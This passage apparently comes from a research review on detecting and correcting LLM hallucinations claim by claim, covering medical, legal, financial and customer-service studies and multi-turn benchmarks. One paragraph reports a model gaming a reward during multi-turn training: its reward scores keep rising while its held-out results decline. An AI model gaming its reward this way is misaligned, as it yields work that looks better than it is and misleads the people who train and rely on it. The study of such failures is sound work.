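OpenAI publishes fact-level test results, but they don't isolate the effect of fact-level training. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong claims was about a third of o3's, but it made nearly as many correct claims per reply (7.2 against 7.7), so shorter replies can't explain most of the improvement. On FActScore's biographies, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it.

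OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The reduction was 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal tests. They are relative reductions, so they don't show how many claims were still wrong.

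The figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra Review* lists a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the table doesn't show whether this is the share of claims or of replies. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always explain its evaluations properly in the model's technical document.

### From single answers to conversations

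Tian's team, Meta's team, and Chen and Asai's team all trained and tested their models on single answers, mostly long ones. Some of the training questions came from real chatbot users, but none of the teams measured whether a model stayed accurate over several turns. Their results apply most directly to a chatbot's answer to a self-contained question.

Conversation adds problems that these rewards don't address. A checker that misreads pronouns could train the model to avoid natural references to earlier turns. A reward for more supported facts could also lead a chatbot to answer small talk with a list of facts.

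Researchers have trained models on dialogue, but with other kinds of reward. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) describes reinforcement learning on replies that draw on a supplied passage, with a single consistency score for the whole reply as the main reward. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the model received a question in pieces over several turns. It earned a reward for answering correctly once it had all the pieces, or for declining to answer when some were missing. Baichuan trained its model on simulated consultations with patients, but it describes the fact-level reward as part of its separate training for health advice.

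A model can still game its reward in longer conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model was trained with simulated users, and its scores on a general quality reward kept rising while its results on a separate test first improved and then declined. It used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

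## Do the gains carry over to medicine?

Medical guidelines suit fact-level checking because they contain many recommendations, doses and cut-off values that a checker can compare with a reply. Errors also matter more than in small talk, since one wrong number can change a patient's treatment. In 2026, two research teams tested check-and-rewrite on medical answers in unusual detail, one with questions about cancer and the other about heart disease. Both used single questions, not conversations, so their results don't show whether a checker can keep track of a patient's case over several turns. The HalluHard benchmark also includes medical questions, but it doesn't test a correction step.

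### Does checking help when the answer already has evidence?

WikiChat's tests didn't separate the effect of checking from that of searching. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, avoided this problem by adding a fact check to a system that already searched medical guidelines, mainly on prostate and breast cancer. GPT-4o carried out every step in the main tests:

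1. The model receives the question and seven guideline passages, and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts (the median answer had seven).
3. The system retrieves seven new passages for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false fact, and the system checks the new version, for up to three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

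With only two labels, a fact that the guidelines don't mention could count as false. The researchers let the checker use the question as evidence too, so that it wouldn't mark patient details, such as age or test results, as false.

Medically trained raters then compared the answers before and after the check:

| Questions | Number | Nothing flagged | Improved | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to design the system | 50 | 56% | 20% | 8% |
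| Prostate and breast cancer, used for testing | 60 | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 20% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 82% | 8% | 3% |

The rest of the answers changed but were about as good as before. Across all four sets, about 41 of the 215 answers improved and nine got worse. Checking therefore improved somewhat on retrieval alone, although it led to no corrections in about two-thirds of cases.

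The largest gain was on cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide together how to treat a patient. No guideline passage directly answers such a case, so the first draft leaves more to improve. However, only one person rated these answers, a medically trained scientist supervised by the physician who had written the prompts and examples. Four blinded physicians rated the answers to the 60 test questions, and only six of those answers improved. An earlier version of the paper, by Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), gives 40% instead of 50% for the tumour-board cases.

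The gain may also come partly from extra evidence. An answer with seven facts leads to seven more searches and up to 49 more passages. In early tests, searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages from the first search. A comparison with one larger search before writing the answer would help show how much the extra evidence contributes.

### How much did the cancer checker miss?

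GPT-4o caught only 46% to 52% of the wrong facts in the three sets that the researchers had not used to design the system. On FineDialFact, it had caught less than two-thirds of the false statements. The detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used to design the system. Only 3% of MedGemma's facts on those questions were hallucinations, probably about a dozen.

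The prompt affected how many facts the checker flagged. Without worked examples, 95% of GPT-4o's flags were right, but it found only 44% of the wrong facts. With four examples, it found 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. Vladika and colleagues chose the four-example prompt because they expected the rewriting step to keep wrongly flagged facts correct.

For GPT-4o, that was mostly true. Rewriting made 17% of its wrongly flagged facts false on the tumour-board cases and none on three other question sets. Other models did more damage. On the design questions, the share was 30% for Gemma 3 27B, 44% for MedGemma and 50% for Llama 3 70B, although each figure comes from only a handful of facts. Medical training alone evidently doesn't make a model a good checker, since with OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical version of Llama 3, the check made 10% of the answers worse and only 4% better.

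The researchers also compared fact-level correction with Self-Refine's whole-answer feedback on AMEGA, a benchmark with 135 questions about 20 patient cases and 1,337 predefined criteria for good answers. GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-level correction and 2.9 from Self-Refine. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 4.4 points from fact-level correction and 0.8 from Self-Refine. For three newer Gemini models, the two methods did not differ significantly. These results fit the earlier evidence that splitting answers into facts helps weak models more than strong ones.

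But AMEGA may miss some of the errors that matter most, because a fixed list of criteria can't cover every mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers, then scored the original and altered answers with the criteria from three other benchmarks. The most common result was the same score for both versions. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the criteria caught least often, though clinicians agreed that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A check could therefore fix a wrong dose, or introduce one, without changing the benchmark score.

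Another advantage of fact checking over Self-Refine is that it can show a doctor where each statement comes from. GPT-4o's first choice of guideline passage was right in 75% of cases, and its top three choices included the right passage in 91.9%. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

### How many flagged claims are really wrong?

Most studies of check-and-rewrite rely on the checker's own verdicts to count errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had people examine every claim that the checker initially flagged. The study used 160 questions based on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. A hundred described a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 asked for facts such as the threshold for a diagnosis.

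GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into claims and compared each guideline claim with five passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer up to three times to fix any refuted claims. The researchers tried four search set-ups: large passages, small passages, small passages from the relevant guideline only, and small passages from the relevant section only. They ran every question three times with each set-up, which produced 1,920 final answers.

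The checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts, counting repeats of the same claim in different runs and set-ups:

| Result of the human audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline didn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

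The researchers count only the first group as true hallucinations. By that standard, 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags were right, depending on the search set-up. The best result came from searching only the relevant section, which the researchers knew because they had written the questions from it. A chatbot would have to work out the section from the user's message.

The audit may slightly underestimate how often the checker's flags are right. An experienced internist reviewed every group of flags that the audit had provisionally labelled as true hallucinations, and rejected three of the 62 groups. The paper describes no such review of the flags labelled as checker errors, so the internist's review could only lower the number of true hallucinations. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims using the same passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims labelled correct in the audit. If all 113 were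 wrong, about 66% of the flags would be right. But both models may have misread the same passages.

Requiring both models to refute a claim before changing it would help somewhat. GPT-5.4 confirmed 383 of GPT-4.1-mini's 606 flags, and 234 of those were true hallucinations, so the share of correct flags would rise from 47% to 61%. But the system would leave uncorrected 50 true hallucinations that GPT-4.1-mini had caught.

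### Why do repeated runs find different errors?

The 284 true hallucinations came from 59 distinct errors, many of which appeared in several runs or set-ups. For each set-up, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors a set-up caught appeared in all three of its runs.

Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times when finding errors matters most, which costs less than two cents per run. But each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so some errors may be missing from a run because GPT-5.4 didn't make them that time. Checking one answer three times might therefore help less than these figures suggest. To find out, the researchers would need to repeat the check on an unchanged answer.

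The percentages also leave out errors that no run flagged, because the audit covered only flagged claims. A separate review of accepted claims found such errors, so the real detection rates must be lower.

Flags were more likely to be right when the set-ups agreed. When all four flagged the same claim, it was a true hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. A developer could use the level of agreement to decide which claims to send to a human expert, though even unanimous flags were often wrong.

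### How does a correct claim become wrong?

When a checker rejects a correct claim, the rewriting model may turn it into an error. This is correction harm, and it can happen even if the rewriting model follows its instructions perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guideline sets the starting dose of a drug at 5 mg for most adults and 2.5 mg for people over 80:

1. The draft correctly says that people over 80 should start with 2.5 mg.
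2. The search returns the passage with the general dose but misses the exception.
3. The checker sees two different numbers and labels the claim refuted.
4. The rewriting model receives the claim and a one-sentence reason for the verdict, and changes the dose to 5 mg.
5. The checker compares the new claim with the same passage and accepts it.

The system then stops because it has nothing left to correct. In the cardiology study, 85% to 95% of runs ended this way, depending on the set-up, but this shows only that the checker flagged no further problems.

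The audit tracked each distinct claim. Of the 59 true hallucinations, 38 ended up correct, eight became weaker but more defensible, and four became wrong in a different way or led to a new error. The other nine stayed wrong or had outcomes that varied between runs. Of the 75 correct claims that the checker had rejected, 15 became wrong and 17 became weaker.

Weaker claims are safer than false ones but can be less useful. Of the 18 distinct claims supported by another source, the system weakened 11. For example, it might replace a clear recommendation with a statement that treatment depends on the patient. A doctor would find nothing false in that reply but would still have to look up the recommendation.

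Better checking could prevent some of this harm. The audit linked 44 flagged claims, including repeats, to correction harm, and GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 45.5% of them. Giving the rewriting model the full passages and letting it reject a verdict might also help, but the study didn't test this.

### Did errors fall by an order of magnitude?

According to the paper's abstract, the system reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7% and cut hallucinated content about tenfold. The tenfold figure compares different units, since it sets 284 flagged claims in the first drafts against 32 final answers that still contained a genuine error.

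The 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, a like-for-like reduction of 83% from 284. Of the 49, 26 were hallucinations that the system had failed to correct, 17 (35%) came from the correction itself, three followed a different version of the guideline, and three were new errors.

Even this comparison includes only errors that the checker still flagged at the end. To estimate how many it had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 had disputed 11 of them, and three of those were wrong. The other 89 were a random sample of claims that both models accepted, and two were wrong. Since disputed claims made up only 11 of the 300 accepted claims from which the researchers drew the sample, the estimated error rate is

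(289 / 300) × (2 / 89) + (11 / 300) × (3 / 11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval for this error rate is 0.7% to 6.7%. The rate is low, but the checker accepted 14,274 claims, so the researchers estimate that about 452 of them were wrong, far more than the 49 errors in the final count.

| Errors counted | First drafts | Final answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors that the checker flagged | 284 | 49 | 83% |
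| Flagged errors plus the estimated number it accepted | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The second row assumes that rewriting neither fixed nor removed the wrongly accepted claims. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the reduction could be from about 19% to 62%. The 1.7% figure has the same limitation. If each of the 452 claims were in a different answer, about 24% of the final answers would contain one, although the true share could be much lower or higher.

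The study also can't show how much of the improvement required fact checking, because GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers without the guidelines. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval alone by asking five models 50 questions based on a German guideline for oral cancer, with and without relevant passages. According to an automatic judge, hallucination fell from 42% to 4% with the passages.

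That is a tenfold reduction, achieved with a single search before writing. The questions, models and measure differ from those in the cardiology study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and the result depends on an automatic judge. Human experts also rated the answers, but they could tell 98.5% of the time which ones drew on the guideline, so their ratings were not truly blind. Still, retrieval alone could plausibly have prevented many of the errors that the cardiology system had to correct. The cancer study is better evidence for what checking adds to retrieval, though its gains were smaller on ordinary guideline questions.

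### Why do numbers and recommendations go wrong?

Most of the hallucinations in the cardiology answers were small changes to real guideline content. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 involved a wrong number, 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and eight misstated its official grade or level of evidence. Another six applied a recommendation to the wrong group of patients. Only six attributed something to a part of the guideline that didn't contain it.

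Cardiology guidelines contain many similar numbers for different conditions and groups of patients, and some of these numbers change between editions. A model can therefore reproduce a real value but apply it to the wrong patient or year. The wording of recommendations is just as easy to confuse. In European cardiology guidelines, a treatment that "is recommended" has a stronger grade than one that "should be considered", but the two phrases can sound alike in ordinary conversation.

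These errors are also hard for a checker to detect, because the false claim and the passage share almost all their words. All five errors the internist found among the accepted claims were of this kind. Two answers gave the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another left 130 out of a target range for blood pressure, one raised the grade of a recommendation, and one extended advice about exercise to too many patients. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five.

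A smaller study shows how a model can miss the urgency of advice. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tested GPT-4o's answer to a woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. The answer first advised her to stop taking it after a positive pregnancy test, but later told her to stop immediately. When GPT-4o checked its own answer, it labelled all 13 claims it found as true and missed the contradiction. Three pharmacists rated three of 16 claims only "mostly true", partly because the answer didn't make the urgency clear. On 20 simple true-or-false statements about drugs, the model agreed with the pharmacists every time.

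A claim can also cite real text that doesn't support it. *VERGE* (2026) describes a check-and-rewrite system that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes. The claims it flagged more often cited real text from a note that didn't support them than text that was invented. A checker that only looks for the quoted words would miss most of these errors.

Searching more widely can catch planted errors but may also produce many false alarms. Farrow and colleagues used a simplified version of SAFE to check 380 answers with planted errors that the benchmark criteria had failed to penalise. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real mistakes.

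### Which version of the guideline is right?

A claim can accurately summarize an old guideline and still be wrong for a patient today. Masimov and colleagues chose recent guidelines partly because the models would probably have memorized older ones. The most recent, on heart valve disease, dates from 2025 and accounts for half the questions.

The results depend on whether outdated claims count as errors. When the researchers calculated how many flags were right, they treated the 37 claims that followed another version of a guideline as false alarms. But they included three such claims when they counted the genuine errors left in the final answers. Counting the 37 claims as errors would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 53%.

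The opposite problem arises when the model's answer follows the new guideline but the checker still uses the old one. The checker may then refute a correct recommendation, and the rewriting model may replace it with outdated advice. This is a more serious form of the problem with Thierry Henry's old job in Monaco, because the system creates an error rather than only missing one. Developers therefore need to replace old guidelines promptly and record the edition of each passage. Showing doctors the edition would also help them notice when the source is out of date.

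### Do medical experts agree on what is wrong?

Experts can agree well when the task is narrow. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed an automatic scorer's verdicts on answers about cancer treatment and agreed on 22 of the 25 items they both saw. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, physicians and a panel of language models judged whether hospital summaries included certain key facts. A single physician's answers matched the majority view of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.67, and the panel's answers matched it with a kappa of 0.81.

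Agreement is lower when experts judge whether a source supports a statement. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports agreement of 0.36 to 0.43 between experts who compared single facts from summaries with the original research abstracts. Using more language models to check each fact reduced the share of unsupported facts that the models accepted.

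In the cancer study, all four physicians agreed in 85% of cases on the test set, but kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues attribute the low kappa to very high chance agreement, since nearly all of the checker's verdicts were right. That explanation is fair, but it is still a problem that the physicians agreed mainly on easy cases and hardly ever agreed unanimously that the checker had made a mistake. Together, the two figures imply that the physicians called a verdict wrong in only about 5% of individual ratings, and that almost all of these ratings came from split votes.

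Health claims from ordinary people are harder still. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five clinical experts claims from Reddit, each with summaries of ten clinical trials. In the final round, the experts' agreement on the overall verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.124. When they could also use their own clinical knowledge, it was −0.184, which is worse than chance. These values are rough because the round included only five claims, but the experts had already spent hours discussing their disagreements and refining the instructions.

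The task was difficult partly because the trials often didn't address the claim. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert found no relevant trial. For example, one person asked whether grapefruit affected two epilepsy drugs, and nobody had tested that combination in a suitable trial. Other claims were too vague. When someone wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping periods. A chatbot could ask what the person meant, unlike a system that only returns a verdict.

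Experts also overlook errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers looked for mistakes first, and GPT-5 then looked for more. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed the disputed passages. Judged by those reviews, an individual first-round reader found only about 20% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 71% to 80%.

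The reviewers didn't always agree with each other either. Two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the passages that both reviewed, and two fact-checkers did so on 67%. These were disputed passages, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. In 12% of their verdicts, the medical experts said they needed to do more research before deciding.

The estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims in the cardiology study were wrong depends on one internist's judgment. Judging a single claim is easier than searching a long answer for mistakes, but a second expert might have found other errors or disagreed with some of the five the internist identified.

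The choice of human labels can change a checker's apparent accuracy far more than that. When Cecil and Freedman used only passages on which all the first readers agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags appeared to be right. When they added the medical experts' verdicts, 90% did.

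## Do the gains carry over to other fields and longer conversations?

A fact-level check works outside Wikipedia topics only if a source covers the new field, replies contain statements that a model can extract, and the checker reads the field's evidence correctly. A company's help pages may lack the rule a customer asks about, and a comforting reply may contain almost no facts. Semnani and colleagues did not test WikiChat in medicine, law or languages other than English.

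Other researchers have since measured gains from fact-level methods in consumer law, finance and customer service. In legal research, scientific literature, coding and emotional support, researchers have measured how often chatbots hallucinate, but not whether correcting individual facts helps. The studies in French, Japanese and Chinese don't test correction either.

### Consumer-law chats

The closest parallel to the Fine-Refine comparison comes from chats about consumer complaints in India. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built several chatbots on Llama-3.1-8B that searched the same legal documents. One was only prompted to stay within the documents. Two others revised that chatbot's replies. The fact-by-fact version split each reply into claims, compared each claim with the documents and rewrote those that failed, while the whole-reply editor looked for errors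 and revised in one step. A fourth chatbot divided the work among roles such as receptionist, paralegal and lawyer. A language model played the user.

| Chatbot | Hallucinations per turn | Chats with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prompt only | 0.77 | 63% |
| Whole-reply editor | 0.45 | 57% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 0.59 | 50% |
| Division into roles | 0.42 | 47% |

The fact-by-fact check reduced hallucinations per turn by about a quarter, and the whole-reply editor reduced them by about 40%. The fact-by-fact check left two fewer chats with any hallucination, but the simulation drew on only 30 chats. An automatic detector counted the hallucinations, and when people reviewed its flags on other chats, only about 54% were correct. Both kinds of check probably helped, but the results give no reason to prefer checking fact by fact.

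### Financial figures

*FinGround* makes the comparison that was missing for WikiChat and for the cardiology system, because it gives the competing systems the same retrieved evidence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a check-and-rewrite system for questions about company reports. These are the results on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from earnings reports:

| System | Hallucinated claims | Correct answers |
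|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Better retrieval cut the hallucination rate by 7.3 points. Checking and rewriting cut it by another 7.7 points to 3.6%, a relative reduction of 68%, but did not raise the share of correct answers. Deleting the flagged claims instead of rewriting them gave the same hallucination rate, but only 70.2% of answers were correct, so rewriting mattered mainly for keeping the answers useful.

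It is hard for a general checker to verify a claim such as "gross margin was 62.4%" because the financial report may list only revenue and costs. FinGround sorts claims into six types. For calculated figures, it picks a formula from 47 templates, looks up the inputs in the report's tables, repeats the calculation and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding. The rounded figure for the Stade de France would fail under that rule because it was 0.9% too low.

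Without claim sorting, the hallucination rate on FinQA doubled to 7.2%. When the researchers applied RARR's style of rewriting without treating each type of claim separately, 34% of the rewritten calculations contained new hallucinations. The full system introduced new errors into 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. As in cardiology, small errors remained hard to catch, and the detector found only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one.

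Most of these tests used single questions. On ConvFinQA, where later questions build on earlier ones, 5.1% of FinGround's claims were hallucinations, only slightly more than on the other financial questions.

A stricter option is to withhold any figure that the system can't confirm. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a checker that works out the formula without looking at the chatbot's answer and takes the inputs from machine-readable company filings. When tested on Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 questions, the checker accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The checker doesn't repair the answers it rejects.

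### Customer service

A customer-service chatbot has to rely on the company's rules and customer records, but human staff often have information that the chatbot doesn't. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) split 2,760 staff replies about a referral programme into 8,680 claims. The documents and records available to the chatbot fully supported only 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. A chatbot that imitated the staff would therefore learn to make claims it couldn't check.

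The researchers used only the supported claims as targets for training. Leaving out smaller terms for searching, following the company's rules and keeping to a reasonable length, their reward is

reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the chatbot's claims that its retrieved evidence supports, and c is roughly the share of the staff's supported claims that the reply covers. A fully supported reply scores 0.3 if it covers none of the staff's supported claims and 1 if it covers them all. A reply that covers them all but has support for only half of its own claims scores 0.5.

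A GPT-5.5 judge flagged 8.6% of the resulting chatbot's answers, compared with 13.6% for the same model trained to imitate GPT-5.5. The resulting chatbot gave a written answer more often (88.9% versus 60.2%), but its responses met the customer's need less often (71.5% versus 80.4%).

Human reviewers confirmed the gain in accuracy in a live trial. They reviewed 800 conversations with each chatbot and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the new chatbot's answers and 5.0% of the imitator's. This is strong evidence that training with a fact-level reward can help outside encyclopaedic topics. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of scoring single claims, because the reward also penalised broken rules and the researchers had no comparable reward that scored whole replies.

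In a second live trial, the share of conversations closed without human staff rose from 63.3% with the company's old chatbot to 80.8% with the new system. This result is more striking than the first trial's, but it is weaker evidence about fact checking because the new system also had better documents and tools, and a closed conversation doesn't always mean a solved problem.

Having GPT-5.5 check its answers before sending them helped much less. When it drafted an answer, looked for unsupported claims and broken rules, and then revised it, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%. Better searching barely changed the trained chatbot's results. On questions that depended on the company's documents, its share of flagged answers went from 8.3% to 8.2% when it was given exactly the right passages.

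Checking statements one at a time misses some customer service errors. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) counts steps in the wrong order as a type of hallucination, and a reply can make this error even if it describes each step of a refund correctly.

### How often do chatbots hallucinate on harder questions?

HalluHard, from February 2026, measures hallucination in four demanding fields but doesn't test any way to correct it. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 250 opening questions each about legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. A language model playing the user asked a natural follow-up question after each of the chatbot's first two replies, for three replies in total. Except in coding, the chatbot had to cite a source for every factual claim.

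For each claim, the judge searches the web, reads the full text of the cited source where it can, and checks whether the reference exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, the chatbot cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

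The table shows some of the results. The first three columns give the percentage of claims that failed, and the last gives the percentage of coding replies with at least one error.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
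| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| With web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| With web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's 4.5% for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, partly because the questions are difficult and the rules are strict. In the legal questions, a real case cited with the wrong year fails, and so does a claim that the source supports only in part. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination because of its citation. The judge matched human labels on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content, but this comparison covered only ten replies about research.

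Web search helped a lot with research and medicine. It made little difference to legal cases for GPT-5.2-thinking or to coding for Claude, where the small increases could be due to chance. Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making the content accurate. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that the source didn't support. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to papers that exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A checker that only confirmed a source exists would miss most of these errors.

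Coding replies need to be checked as a whole rather than claim by claim, because a checker that searches the web for a function the reply itself defined will find nothing and wrongly flag it. Fan and colleagues therefore had the judge read the whole reply and look for software packages, functions or settings that don't exist. As a result, HalluHard's overall averages mix rates per claim with rates per reply.

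The models in HalluHard all date from 2025, but newer models aren't always better at staying within a source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a ranking from October 2026 in which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising supplied documents. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

### Legal systems with a fixed source

Error rates per claim can be much lower when a chatbot answers from one body of law. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve passages from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or from a national civil code in French. With GPT-5 and a keyword search, an average of 1.5% of the claims about the GDPR lacked support or contradicted the evidence. But the answers averaged 17.9 claims each, and 20.1% of answers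 contained at least one such claim.

Correction is harder to justify when only 1.5% of claims are wrong. Suppose a checker caught every error and wrongly rejected only 5% of the good claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 15 bad ones and about 49 good ones, so about three-quarters of its corrections would be to claims that were already right. A checker that helps an error-prone chatbot can therefore make a more accurate one worse.

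Das and colleagues also found that questions with a false premise were especially likely to produce hallucinations. If a user asks how to appeal under a rule that doesn't exist, the chatbot can describe the appeal without stating that the rule exists. Splitting the reply into individual claims may then produce no claim that the rule exists, so the checker needs to examine the question too.

Claim checkers benefit from access to legal sources. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against a fixed set of sources. On 141 claims, it made five serious errors, while the same model without the sources made 20. Lawyers nearly always cite cases that support their claims, so test sets for legal checkers have few natural examples of false claims. The benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) therefore includes artificial ones, some made by replacing a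 name with another from the same judgment.

### Do errors build up over a conversation?

In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suspect that models build on their own mistakes, since each reply takes the whole conversation as input. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first reply reappeared later, depending on the model. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later turns, probably because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

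A checker that counts the conversation as evidence, as the dialogue fact score's checker can, may mark a repeated mistake as supported because the chatbot said it earlier. A safer rule would count users' statements about themselves as evidence but require an outside source for everything the chatbot has said.

A statement can also lose its basis when someone changes their mind. Suppose a user plans a trip around a budget of £2,000, the chatbot recommends a hotel, and the user then halves the budget. The hotel's price is still correct, but the recommendation no longer makes sense. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, address this with a map of which statements depend on which. A language model labels each contribution to the conversation, for example as an observation, a guess or a revision, and an ordinary program updates the map. A new statement a passes if

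D(a) ⊆ S

D(a) contains a and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, and S contains the statements that still hold. When the budget changes, the program can follow the links to every conclusion that depended on it. RARR lacked such links when it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers but left his counting unchanged.

Five models answered questions using either the map or retrieval from the same conversation. On ReviseQA, which changes the facts seven times, GPT-4o got all seven answers right in 34.8% of cases with the map and 24.2% with retrieval. In another test, new facts replaced 35% to 40% of the old ones. Accuracy on simple questions ranged from 46% to 95% across models with retrieval, and from 94% to 98% with the map. On questions that combine several facts, accuracy was at most 13% with retrieval and at least 64% with the map. But on these questions the map also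 followed the links between facts, while retrieval only returned the 50 best matches, so tracking revisions doesn't explain the whole gain.

The advantage was smaller in long, open conversations. On questions that involved a revised premise, the map scored 0.249 and retrieval 0.202, a significant difference for three of the five models. When nothing relevant had changed, the scores were about equal, at 0.347 and 0.353. Keeping such a map therefore seems worthwhile mainly in conversations where plans or facts change. The map also doesn't verify that statements are true. If nobody withdraws an invented court case, it stays in S, and every claim based on it passes.

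Another option is to train on whole conversations, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *SALMONN-duo* with a voice assistant for airline, shop and telephone-service tasks. When they rewarded only completed tasks, its hallucination score was 0.77, where lower is better. Adding rewards for avoiding hallucinations and following company policy lowered the score to 0.62, but a further reward for using the assistant's slower back-end model sparingly raised it to 0.72. Because the added hallucination and policy rewards were judged turn by turn, this experiment doesn't show what checking single facts would add.

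### When the user is the source

In emotional support, the relevant facts often come from the user. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 81 situations, such as stress at work or the end of a relationship. A detector checked whether places, times, events and other details came from the user's words or from a tool like a map or weather service. It ignored general comfort and everyday advice, which a strict checker would have labelled "not enough information".

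Access to tools lowered the hallucination rate for all nine models, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 64.9% to 21.0% of factual content for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 62.5% to 57.6% for one of the Qwen models. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the lowest rate both without tools (11.4%) and with them (7.2%). It made factual claims in only about half of its replies, so its low rates may be partly due to vague replies. Sui and colleagues gave the models more information before they replied, but didn't test correcting the replies afterwards.

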